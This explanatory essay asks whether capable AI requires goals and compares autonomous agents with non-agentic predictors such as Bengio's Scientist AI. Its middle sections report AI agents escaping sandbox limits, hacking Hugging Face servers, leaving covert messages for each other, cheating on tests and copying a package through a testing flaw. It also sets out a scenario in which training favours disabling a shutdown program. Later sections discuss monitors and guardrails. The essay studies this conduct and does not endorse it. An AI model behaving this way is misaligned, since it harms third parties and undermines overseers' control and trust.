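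Some evidence links adaptability to success on longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested AI agents on simple exercises meant to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. The results are preliminary, and better models may simply do better at both.

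The argument relies heavily on how it defines wanting. A language model in a scaffold already works around obstacles to whatever aim its prompt contains, so by Soares's standard it wants things, and changing the prompt changes what it wants. In the discussion under his post, one critic objected that arguments for catastrophe need goals that people can't control, and that wanting in this sense doesn't imply such goals. A defender replied that such a system still wants something, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. Both accepted that control would become less certain if most of a system's skill came from reinforcement learning.

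This exchange mixes three claims that can all be true: a system can compute a plan without pursuing it, a system can pursue a task without keeping any goal afterward, and training on long tasks tends to give a system lasting goals.

### Computing a plan without pursuing it

A chess program can find the best move for White and then the best move for Black without favouring either side. Similarly, a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divides agency into four parts that a person normally combines but separate systems could supply. The table applies his division to an invented town preparing for floods.

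| Part of agency | What it contributes | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What to aim for | The town council |
| Situational awareness | The facts that matter for the goal | River sensors and a forecasting model |
| Planning capacity | Actions that would serve the goal | A language model that answers the council's questions |
| Implementation capacity | The power to act | Work crews and pump operators |

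The language model would plan equally well for a council that preferred to move everyone uphill. Soares could correctly reply that the town as a whole still wants something, but that want belongs to the council, which voters can replace.

Cotton-Barratt does not claim that such a planner is easy to build. Training a strong general planner might accidentally give it aims of its own, much as a human adviser can have ulterior motives. Splitting up the work also has a drawback, because somebody has to tell the planner everything it needs to know about the town.

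### What a capable agent must know

This division would fail if knowing how the world works already involved having goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about the converse, whether pursuing goals involves having knowledge. A world model here is a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation.

Their theorem covers agents that can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, so a smaller δ means a better agent. Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

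|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result with a 50% probability and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fail at most of what it tries, but if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps, its error is still at most about 0.03.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, a key might open a stiff lock only some of the time. A researcher has the agent try the key 100 times and lets it choose whether to aim for more than k successes or at most k. If the agent switches from the higher goal to the lower one when k reaches about 70, it is acting as though the key works 70 per cent of the time.

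Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the world. The model's average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also assumes that an agent can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

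The length of the task is essential because an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

So a general agent must have a world model, but having a world model does not make something an agent. A street map, for example, can help people reach many places, but it contains no destination. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles as essentially world models. This supports Bengio's design, but they also point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good actions for any well-defined objective. Anyone who has such a model therefore needs to add only a goal and a planning program to make an agent.

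The planning may still be difficult. Five options at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion possible sequences. A program can use shortcuts to find the best one in a tiny simulated world, but in a real research project it needs a way to pick out the few sequences worth considering. The theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a world model, but it doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, so it doesn't show where that skill comes from.

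### Does learning to act make a model worse at predicting?

Separate evidence comes from language models that developers have trained to be assistants. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the original versions of two families of models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on human ratings. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting the next token on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news. They were worse even on conversations between people and chatbots, and further training on each kind of text did not close the gap.

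The assistants' text had become more predictable. When continuing their own text, they gave their first choice of token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. The researchers also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. The assistants' answers to a given prompt often contained the same long phrases in the same order, as if they followed a hidden outline.

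Li and colleagues suggest that a system that acts, for example by writing a long, coherent answer, must be able to predict what it will write later, so it limits itself to predictable text. A system that predicts what people might write has to preserve all the uncertainty in it. The researchers argue that a model of fixed size must therefore give up some of its ability to predict to get better at acting, or the reverse.

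Their results support Bengio's plan to train a Predictor separately, but they also lend some support to Soares. Predictors are bad at staying coherent over long texts, because one incoherent word makes the next more likely. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a slip at each word, about 86 per cent of its 2,000-word texts would contain at least one. Li and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of model, with the predictor simulating what might happen and the agent deciding what to do. That would keep the predictions accurate but would still require an agent.

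The models in this experiment are old, and the researchers studied only one way of turning a predictor into an assistant. Their argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is also more speculative than their measurements. Later tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic compared what each model could do with how fully it used those abilities to pursue a given goal. Most models did not use their abilities fully. This suggests that capability and goal-directedness can differ to some extent, although the tests covered goals given in a prompt, not lasting goals.

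### Bred to be useful

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people expect intelligent machines to want things because every intelligence they have met evolved. Evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, so all their abilities are tied to those ends. Drexler argues that developers instead select AI systems for performance and usefulness, not for whether they continue to exist. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on tasks, researchers keep the designs that perform well, and companies release the systems that customers find useful.

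He compares the process to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cows give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to look after them. In his view, AI development usually results in "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. It can pursue the task with great skill and have no stake in anything afterwards. Training a system to win a game, for example, does not train it to want to play.

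The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar distinction in *What Does AI Want?*, where he says that people use the word "goal" both for the fixed drives of evolved creatures and for the narrow, temporary targets of computer programs. He adds that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true, but a single request can start an agent that works for days, which makes his point less comforting.

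The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich challenge that argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Drexler's comparison with cows is apt if people keep choosing the systems that serve them, but it would fail if systems spread by themselves.

Drexler allows that goals can appear in other ways. A system may copy them from human writing or acquire them through reinforcement learning, and a company's pursuit of profit can also produce them. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on conditions that developers could change. In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. It also argues that people who say capability brings dangerous agency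 have the heavier burden of proof, because they need to show this for every sufficiently capable system, while Drexler needs to show only that some designs avoid it.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that safe designs are impossible. But many people who worry about AI make the weaker claim that the methods companies actually use tend to produce dangerous agents. A safer design doesn't answer that claim if nobody adopts it, and companies are less likely to adopt one when customers want agents.

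Drexler's argument from selection also has a gap, since training can favour survival even when no one rewards it directly. Suppose a maintenance program stops agents in one training run out of ten, and they finish their work in all the others. An unfinished run gets no reward. An agent that disables the program finishes every run instead of nine in ten, so training will favour disabling it. This would count as contingent agency, but long tasks with a reward at the end are enough to cause it.

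Developers could train an AI to work on long projects without rewarding it for the final outcome. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post described an AI that works on a six-month project while a human reviewer rates each hour's actions by how sensible they look. Because its training wouldn't depend on how the project turned out, the AI would be less likely to acquire a six-month goal. It might instead learn to do whatever the reviewer will think is sensible. It could also perform worse, because the reviewer may mark down an odd step that would have worked.

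### Agents that would not give up

The question of lasting goals became practical in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened that July when the company tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

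The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, agents started a new message board. They also used previously unknown security flaws to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions by breaking into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model.

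OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

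OpenAI also describes a smaller case, in which an agent was assigned to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, and copied that package into its submission. Its written reasoning included the question of whether this was allowed and the conclusion, "We just need solve. Fine." The agent received a high reward.

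The copied package shows what can go wrong with outcome-based training, which rewards a result however the agent got it. The agent found a bad way to succeed, and the reward made similar behaviour more likely. The evidence is less direct for the ExploitGym incident. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the incident.

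Agents trained this way might not give up on a task that has no honest solution, because even cheating that rarely works scores higher on average than stopping. Stopping earns 0 points, while cheating that works one time in 100 earns an average of 0.01. If the developers gave 0.2 points for correctly reporting that the task was impossible, cheating would have to work more than one time in five to score higher. OpenAI is now adding rewards for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

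### Bengio's explanation

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traces this behaviour to imitation and reward, the two sources of accidental goals that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. He distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning, based on whether the model is rewarded for reasoning that reaches correct answers, completing tasks with tools, or giving responses that people approve of. After training ends, he says, a model trained this way still acts as if rewards were coming. This would explain why agents worked so hard for a good score on ExploitGym, which was only a test.

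Bengio suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. He expects them to pursue instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, and to cooperate with each other when their goals overlap. He also expects misbehaviour to become more severe as agents become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

The July agents only partly fit this picture. They cooperated and divided the work, as Bengio's account predicts. But they also got in each other's way, and some forgot their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One agent stopped because it recognised that an attack was unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part at all. These agents were persistent, but many did not stick to a single target in the way Soares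 describes.

The agents also do not seem to have had a basic drive to survive. Defense One (2026) reports that some sacrificed themselves during the attack. This supports Drexler's view that AI does not inherit the drives of animals, but it is not very reassuring, because the agents still broke into another company's servers.

The setting also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and using ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A fixed goal in the weights should be harder to suppress, although a model might also behave better because the normal setting resembles the one where it learned good behaviour.

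Most of what is known about the training comes from OpenAI itself. Researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and focused on a single week in July. OpenAI had seen warning signs as early as May.

Bengio's account implies that outcome-based training is a likely cause of the misbehaviour. The incident can't show that capability itself was to blame, because the research model was both good at long tasks and trained with rewards for results. Nobody ran the same test on an equally capable model trained without those rewards.

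## How does the useful work of non-agentic systems compare with that of agents?

People will choose between agents and other systems mostly by what each can do, whether or not great capability requires goals. Researchers have argued about this choice since at least 2012, when AI agents did little useful work, and recent results provide evidence about several of their predictions.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

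In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best serve some purpose. The tool then displays that action and its likely results, while the agent carries it out.

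Karnofsky argued that these steps are separate in nearly all software, so programmers can leave out the execution. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Such a Tool AI would not even have the goal of answering well, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. It could also help researchers work out how to make agents safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that both the calculation and the display are harder than they sound. He pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch of a program scores every possible action, which not even Google Maps can do. A program has to pick out a few promising options, and on hard problems it may have to invent a way of doing so. People needed about 30 years and original research to find a program that solves any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that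 outdid them would also have to be capable of such research.

Explaining a tool's answers is difficult because people may not understand the reasons for a good one. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users may have to take it on faith that the protein works. The designers could tell the tool to prefer plans that people understand, but then it would be choosing explanations for their effect on the reader, which is close to what an agent does.

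Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without the user's approval. In his view, programmers make software ask for human advice only where the advice is worth the delay, which it usually isn't.

In a 2023 comment on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one reader thought both men had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected but was hardly agentic. The commenter thought AI would probably become more agentic, and it since has.

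### Why users might prefer agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they act faster and learn better.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, by which the steps of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a tool takes ten hours to plan a job and a person takes one hour to approve the plan. If the tool becomes 100 times as fast, the total time falls from 11 hours to 1.1. Another 100-fold speedup saves only about six more minutes, because the approval now takes up almost all the time. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gains proportionally more by dropping the approval.

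Human approval can also stop being useful. Branwen gives the example of advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Branwen argues that an agent, when learning, can choose which data to collect and how long to think about them. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a drug becomes toxic, and each test gives a clear answer. Testing every whole-milligram dose takes about 1,000 tests, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. It reached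 professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had contained.

However, choosing data well does not always require an agent. Halving the range is a fixed rule that takes a few lines of code. Branwen counts attention, the mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, as a form of action, but pure predictors use attention too. Karnofsky had already suggested that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. This would preserve most of the reduction in tests, though people would have to run the remaining ones. AlphaGo is a harder case because nobody could have approved every move in millions of practice games, but those games took place inside a computer, where a bad move did no harm.

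Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can never do worse than tools, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it covers only performance, not the damage that a system free to act can do and a tool could not.

### Protein structures without an agent

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much a predictor can achieve with a good archive of data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the protein's atoms from the order of the molecules in the chain, and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured.

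In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures. By October 2024, when two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

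AlphaFold also weakens Yudkowsky's objection about the cancer protein, because it shows that an answer nobody understands can still be useful if somebody can check it. Biologists can't follow how the network gets from sequence to shape, but they can make the protein and measure its shape.

Much of AlphaFold's success came from the archive of protein structures, which biologists had spent decades filling with measurements of one well-defined quantity. Few important questions have a comparable archive. Even when a protein's shape is known, other people and programs must do most of the work of developing a drug. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that narrow predictors can be useful, but weaker evidence that a general predictor such as Scientist AI would do as well on questions about politics or business.

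### Taking chess lessons from a network

People can get knowledge from a model as well as predictions. The researcher Chris Olah has suggested an approach now known as microscope AI. People would train a model, inspect what it had learned and apply that knowledge themselves, without deploying the model to make decisions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried something like this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They wanted to find ideas in the network that top players lacked, and to teach them:

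1. They searched AlphaZero's latent space for directions that accompanied its plans over several moves. Each direction represented a possible concept.
2. They kept directions that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
3. They tested whether another AI program could learn each concept from examples, and discarded those it could not.
4. They turned positions that illustrated the remaining concepts into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

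Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
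|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster, who had solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, called the idea clever after seeing it and then solved two of the four new ones.

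Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the fourth player solved only one more puzzle and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations. The new puzzles may also have been easier. On one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but not afterwards.

Microscope AI still requires training an agent if the knowledge comes from one. AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, which was safe because it could only play a board game. A general model that learned by acting in the world could be dangerous before anyone inspected it. Teaching people what a model has learned is also slow. Some of the world's best chess players still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lessons, so someone who only wants a good move would do better to use the program.

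### How long can agents work alone?

The evaluation organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete in half of attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would take. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

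The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But people differ in speed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between them would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into either 12 or 62.

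Agents did much worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work with checkable answers suits agents for two reasons. Developers can use an automatic check as the reward in reinforcement learning, so models get a great deal of practice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way. The check also lets users discard failures after training. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, five attempts will include at least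 one success 97 per cent of the time. This makes a fairly reliable system if a test can recognise the success, but without a test the user has no way to tell which answers are right.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

Mathematics has the strictest checks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or programs write a proof as code, and the computer verifies every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 notable problems and many small errors in the published record, and produced a new result in group theory.

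*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the initial blueprint that people gave the agents. The blueprint organises the theorem into milestones and shows which papers and books supply each part.

A simpler system might have been enough. A program could take one statement from the blueprint, have a predictive model suggest the next step, and use Lean to accept or reject it, repeating this until it found a proof or ran out of time. This bounded service would have no goals for the rest of the project, and it wouldn't have to be trustworthy because Lean would catch its mistakes.

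A large proof does not come as a neat list of statements. Han Yangmei's article in *China Science Daily* (2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that a team led from Tsinghua University used on part of the same classification. The team could not know in advance how many sources it would need. Authors defined the same terms differently, published arguments had gaps, and Lean could not check whether the code faithfully expressed what the authors meant. A program that only searches for a proof of the statement it is given cannot solve these problems.

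FormaTheoria divides the work into stages for finding literature, translating it, proving statements, reviewing the results and resolving conflicts. When something is doubtful, it stops and asks a person. This design resembles Drexler's bounded services, although AI agents do the work. In a little over six months, it completed four theorems and wrote more than 994,000 lines. Axiom's agents wrote over 40 times as much in under a month, but the two projects used different staff, models and computers, so the gap doesn't show how much the agents' freedom contributed. Researchers could measure this by giving the same model and computing budget to a fixed search program and to a team of agents.

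FormaTheoria also keeps a map of what it has proved and which approaches have failed, so that later work can build on it. This is a working example of the cumulative store that Drexler wants. FormaTheoria's longest chain of results is 458 levels deep. If each level were only 98 per cent reliable and the errors were independent, the whole chain would have about one chance in 10,000 of being right. Lean prevents logical errors from accumulating this way, but no such checker exists for claims about medicine or history.

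A checker can also approve each step in place of a person. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed more than two working years to approve them. Because Lean checks the proof, people need to examine only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

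Lean checks the proof but not what the agents do while they write it. Agents with network access could write a correct proof and also break into a server, and OpenAI's agents did break into one during their hacking tests. Anthropic later had 1,000 agents reproduce the Fermat proof with general tools and a shared database, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes several layers of safety controls that the company used. A search program that can only send proof steps to Lean would need far fewer controls.

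### Comparing kinds of work

The advantage of an agent depends on how much of a job consists of trying something, seeing the result and trying again.

| Kind of work | What a system can do without being an agent | What an agent can add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Estimate an answer from existing data, as AlphaFold does | Collecting data that the archive lacks |
| Explanation | Supply reasons and examples for people to study | Running tests to settle a question that comes up |
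| Design | Propose and rank candidates | Building, testing and revising them |
| Software | Write code for a programmer to run | Running the code and fixing errors for hours |
| Experiment | Rank possible experiments for people to run | Running a long series without a break |
| Fast response | React by fixed rules, as a car's stability control does | Handling situations that nobody foresaw |

Agents most clearly outperform non-agentic systems in software development. A program's behaviour is hard to predict from reading its code, tests take seconds, and one job may need hundreds of corrections. With a non-agentic model, a programmer would have to copy every error message back to it and would be the slowest part of the process.

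A predictor can do much of the reasoning needed to design experiments. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that scientific discovery does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs. A standard method is to calculate how much information each experiment should provide. Suppose two explanations for a battery's early failure are equally likely. Test A has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result under one explanation and 10 per cent under the other. For test B, the chances are 60 and 50 per cent. Learning which explanation is right would provide one bit of information. On average, test A provides about 0.53 bits and test B about 0.007, so a short program that compares the predictions would recommend test A.

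Using an agent instead of a non-agentic tool often saves little time, because most of the time goes to steps that an agent cannot speed up, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If an experiment takes ten days and a person needs two hours to approve it, dropping the approval saves less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent would save a much larger share in simulations that take a minute each. In drug design, a company that screens molecules with a predictor still has to test the best ones in patients, and those trials take years whether an agent or a chemist chose the molecule.

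Some systems have to act without approval because a person can't respond in time, as when a car must brake suddenly. But a system that acts within milliseconds does not have to plan far ahead. Stability control has direct control of a car's brakes, but its job is very limited, and engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone drives the car. The need for speed is a reason to let a system act without approval, but it isn't a reason to give it broad goals. A general agent would be more useful in emergencies that the engineers had not foreseen, though it would also be harder to test for those.

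### Would Scientist AI cost too much and come too late?

Even for work that a predictor could do, someone has to build one that is good enough. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the most advanced AI is improving so fast and costs so much to match. A Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has raised, even with the money Canada and Germany have since promised.

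In METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold in a year. If the trend continues, a Scientist AI that was one year behind would compete with agents that could do tasks about ten times as long as agents could when its developers began.

Bengio replies that developers could keep almost all their current techniques and data, and that a Scientist AI would not have to cost more than an ordinary model of the same size. It could also be useful before it matches the leading models, because companies could add a predictor to the monitors they already use to check their agents. This monitoring would work less well the further the predictor fell behind the agents it checks.

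Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might prove more capable than current models, because companies would be putting more money into it if that were so. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. LawZero published the theory in July, so companies can now judge it. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the present race might have more reason to bet on a different method, and Bengio found this plausible.

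Bengio's final reply is that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. He considers even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, so he thinks it would be irrational to ignore a promising approach. The high stakes are a strong reason to fund the research, but they do not make it more likely to finish in time.

He also no longer presents Scientist AI only as an alternative to agents. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that after the guardrail he plans to build one from the same predictor. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose accordingly. Such an agent could do work that a predictor can't, but checking every option takes computation. If it considered 50 actions at each of 1,000 steps, a single job would require 50,000 estimates,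 each accurate enough to rely on.

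## What dangers remain when the system itself has no goals?

Even if LawZero builds a Predictor that is honest, accurate and free of hidden goals, some dangers would remain. Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee would cover harm an AI does of its own accord, but not harm that "bad people" do with it. The safety guarantee in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, a dataset or prior that someone has rigged, hostile queries, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. It leaves people to decide what counts as harm.

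### Honest answers, harmful uses

An accurate answer about a poison helps a murderer as much as a doctor. The guardrail works best when the question is suspicious, but health officials planning vaccinations and someone planning an attack might both ask how a disease would spread through a city. If one asker in a million means harm, each answer adds very little to the predicted risk, but ten million answers would reach about ten such people. This is why the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would regulate an AI with expert knowledge of virology more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive.

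Much harmful use would be legal. A media company could ask the Predictor which of 50 designs for a news feed would keep teenagers scrolling longest, and then use it. A guardrail would stop the company only if someone had listed wasted time as a harm. According to *Book Review*, Drexler worries more about people misusing AI services, for example to build an endlessly addictive social network, than about the services themselves going wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a related concern that AI may help companies far more with increasing clicks and profits, which are easy to measure, than with providing real value to users, which is harder to measure.

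### When the evidence is wrong

An honest Predictor should at least be uncertain when it has little data. Suppose 30 patients over 85 have taken a new combination of drugs and none has bled. If the true risk were 10 per cent, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no bleeds (0.9³⁰), so the Predictor could not rule out a serious danger.

Biased data can make the Predictor confidently wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of a hospital's patients bleed, but half of those then go to another hospital that doesn't share its records. The first hospital's data will show a risk of 10 per cent. Collecting records from 30,000 patients instead of 30 would only make the Predictor more confident in the wrong figure, unless something else in the data pointed to the missing cases. The safety theorem doesn't protect against this error, because its estimate of danger comes from the same mistaken posterior.

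Contextualization gives some protection against deliberately planted claims because it records them only as things somebody said. Bengio and colleagues consider this defence partial, since an attacker might corrupt the contextualizing program or distort the training data as a whole. They think it would be hard to select data that made an honest posterior cause a particular harm, but they leave such attacks out of their analysis. The people who run the system would be best placed to attempt them.

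### Who controls the knowledge?

The owner of a widely used knowledge store decides which sources to include and who may consult them, and can abuse this power without adding any false claims. If every doctor in a country relied on one store, its owner could keep a dangerous drug in use for six more months by delaying an unfavourable study.

Whoever decides what counts as harm also gains power. A hospital might set the guardrail to prevent injuries to patients, while a government might set it to prevent unauthorised protests. The same honest Predictor would then help block messages that made a protest more likely. Auditors could read the rule, but if they worked for that government, they would report that the system was working as intended. Bengio and colleagues say people should choose the harmful event, but they call the choice an important and very difficult question and do not resolve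 it.

Bengio told Wiblin that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he now sees a technical way to prevent the accident. He proposes a treaty committing countries to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. A small group of countries could start it.

Be Giant reports that LawZero wants to move control of AI from the few companies that build it to the people who use and deploy it. Spreading control makes domination harder but gives more people the chance to misuse the system. If each holder independently had a 1 per cent chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of 50 holders would do so is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described the same trade-off for models that anyone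 can download, which spread power but also let bad actors remove the safety features. A freely downloadable Scientist AI would have this weakness too, since its guardrail is ordinary program code.

### A guard that need not act

Bengio argues that the Predictor could check other companies' agents without being an agent itself, because rejecting a dangerous action takes only a good prediction of its consequences. Companies already use monitors, but he considers them too weak to keep up with very powerful agents. If companies used the strongest agents as monitors instead, those agents might deceive the people relying on them. He compares a monitor to a prison guard with the keys, who must not lie even though the prisoner may.

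*AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the operator could add a separate check, such as testing the patch on a spare machine first.

Blocking an agent's action is harder than withholding an answer. A driverless car in the fast lane cannot do nothing when the guardrail rejects its next move. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases. The car might slow down and pull over, but someone has to work out a suitable default for every kind of job.

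### From guard to agent

The same kind of scaffold that turns a language model into an agent would also turn the Predictor into one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI agent, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. With such a scaffold, the Predictor would reach the fourth level, where people decide which functions the program has, but the system decides which to use, when and how.

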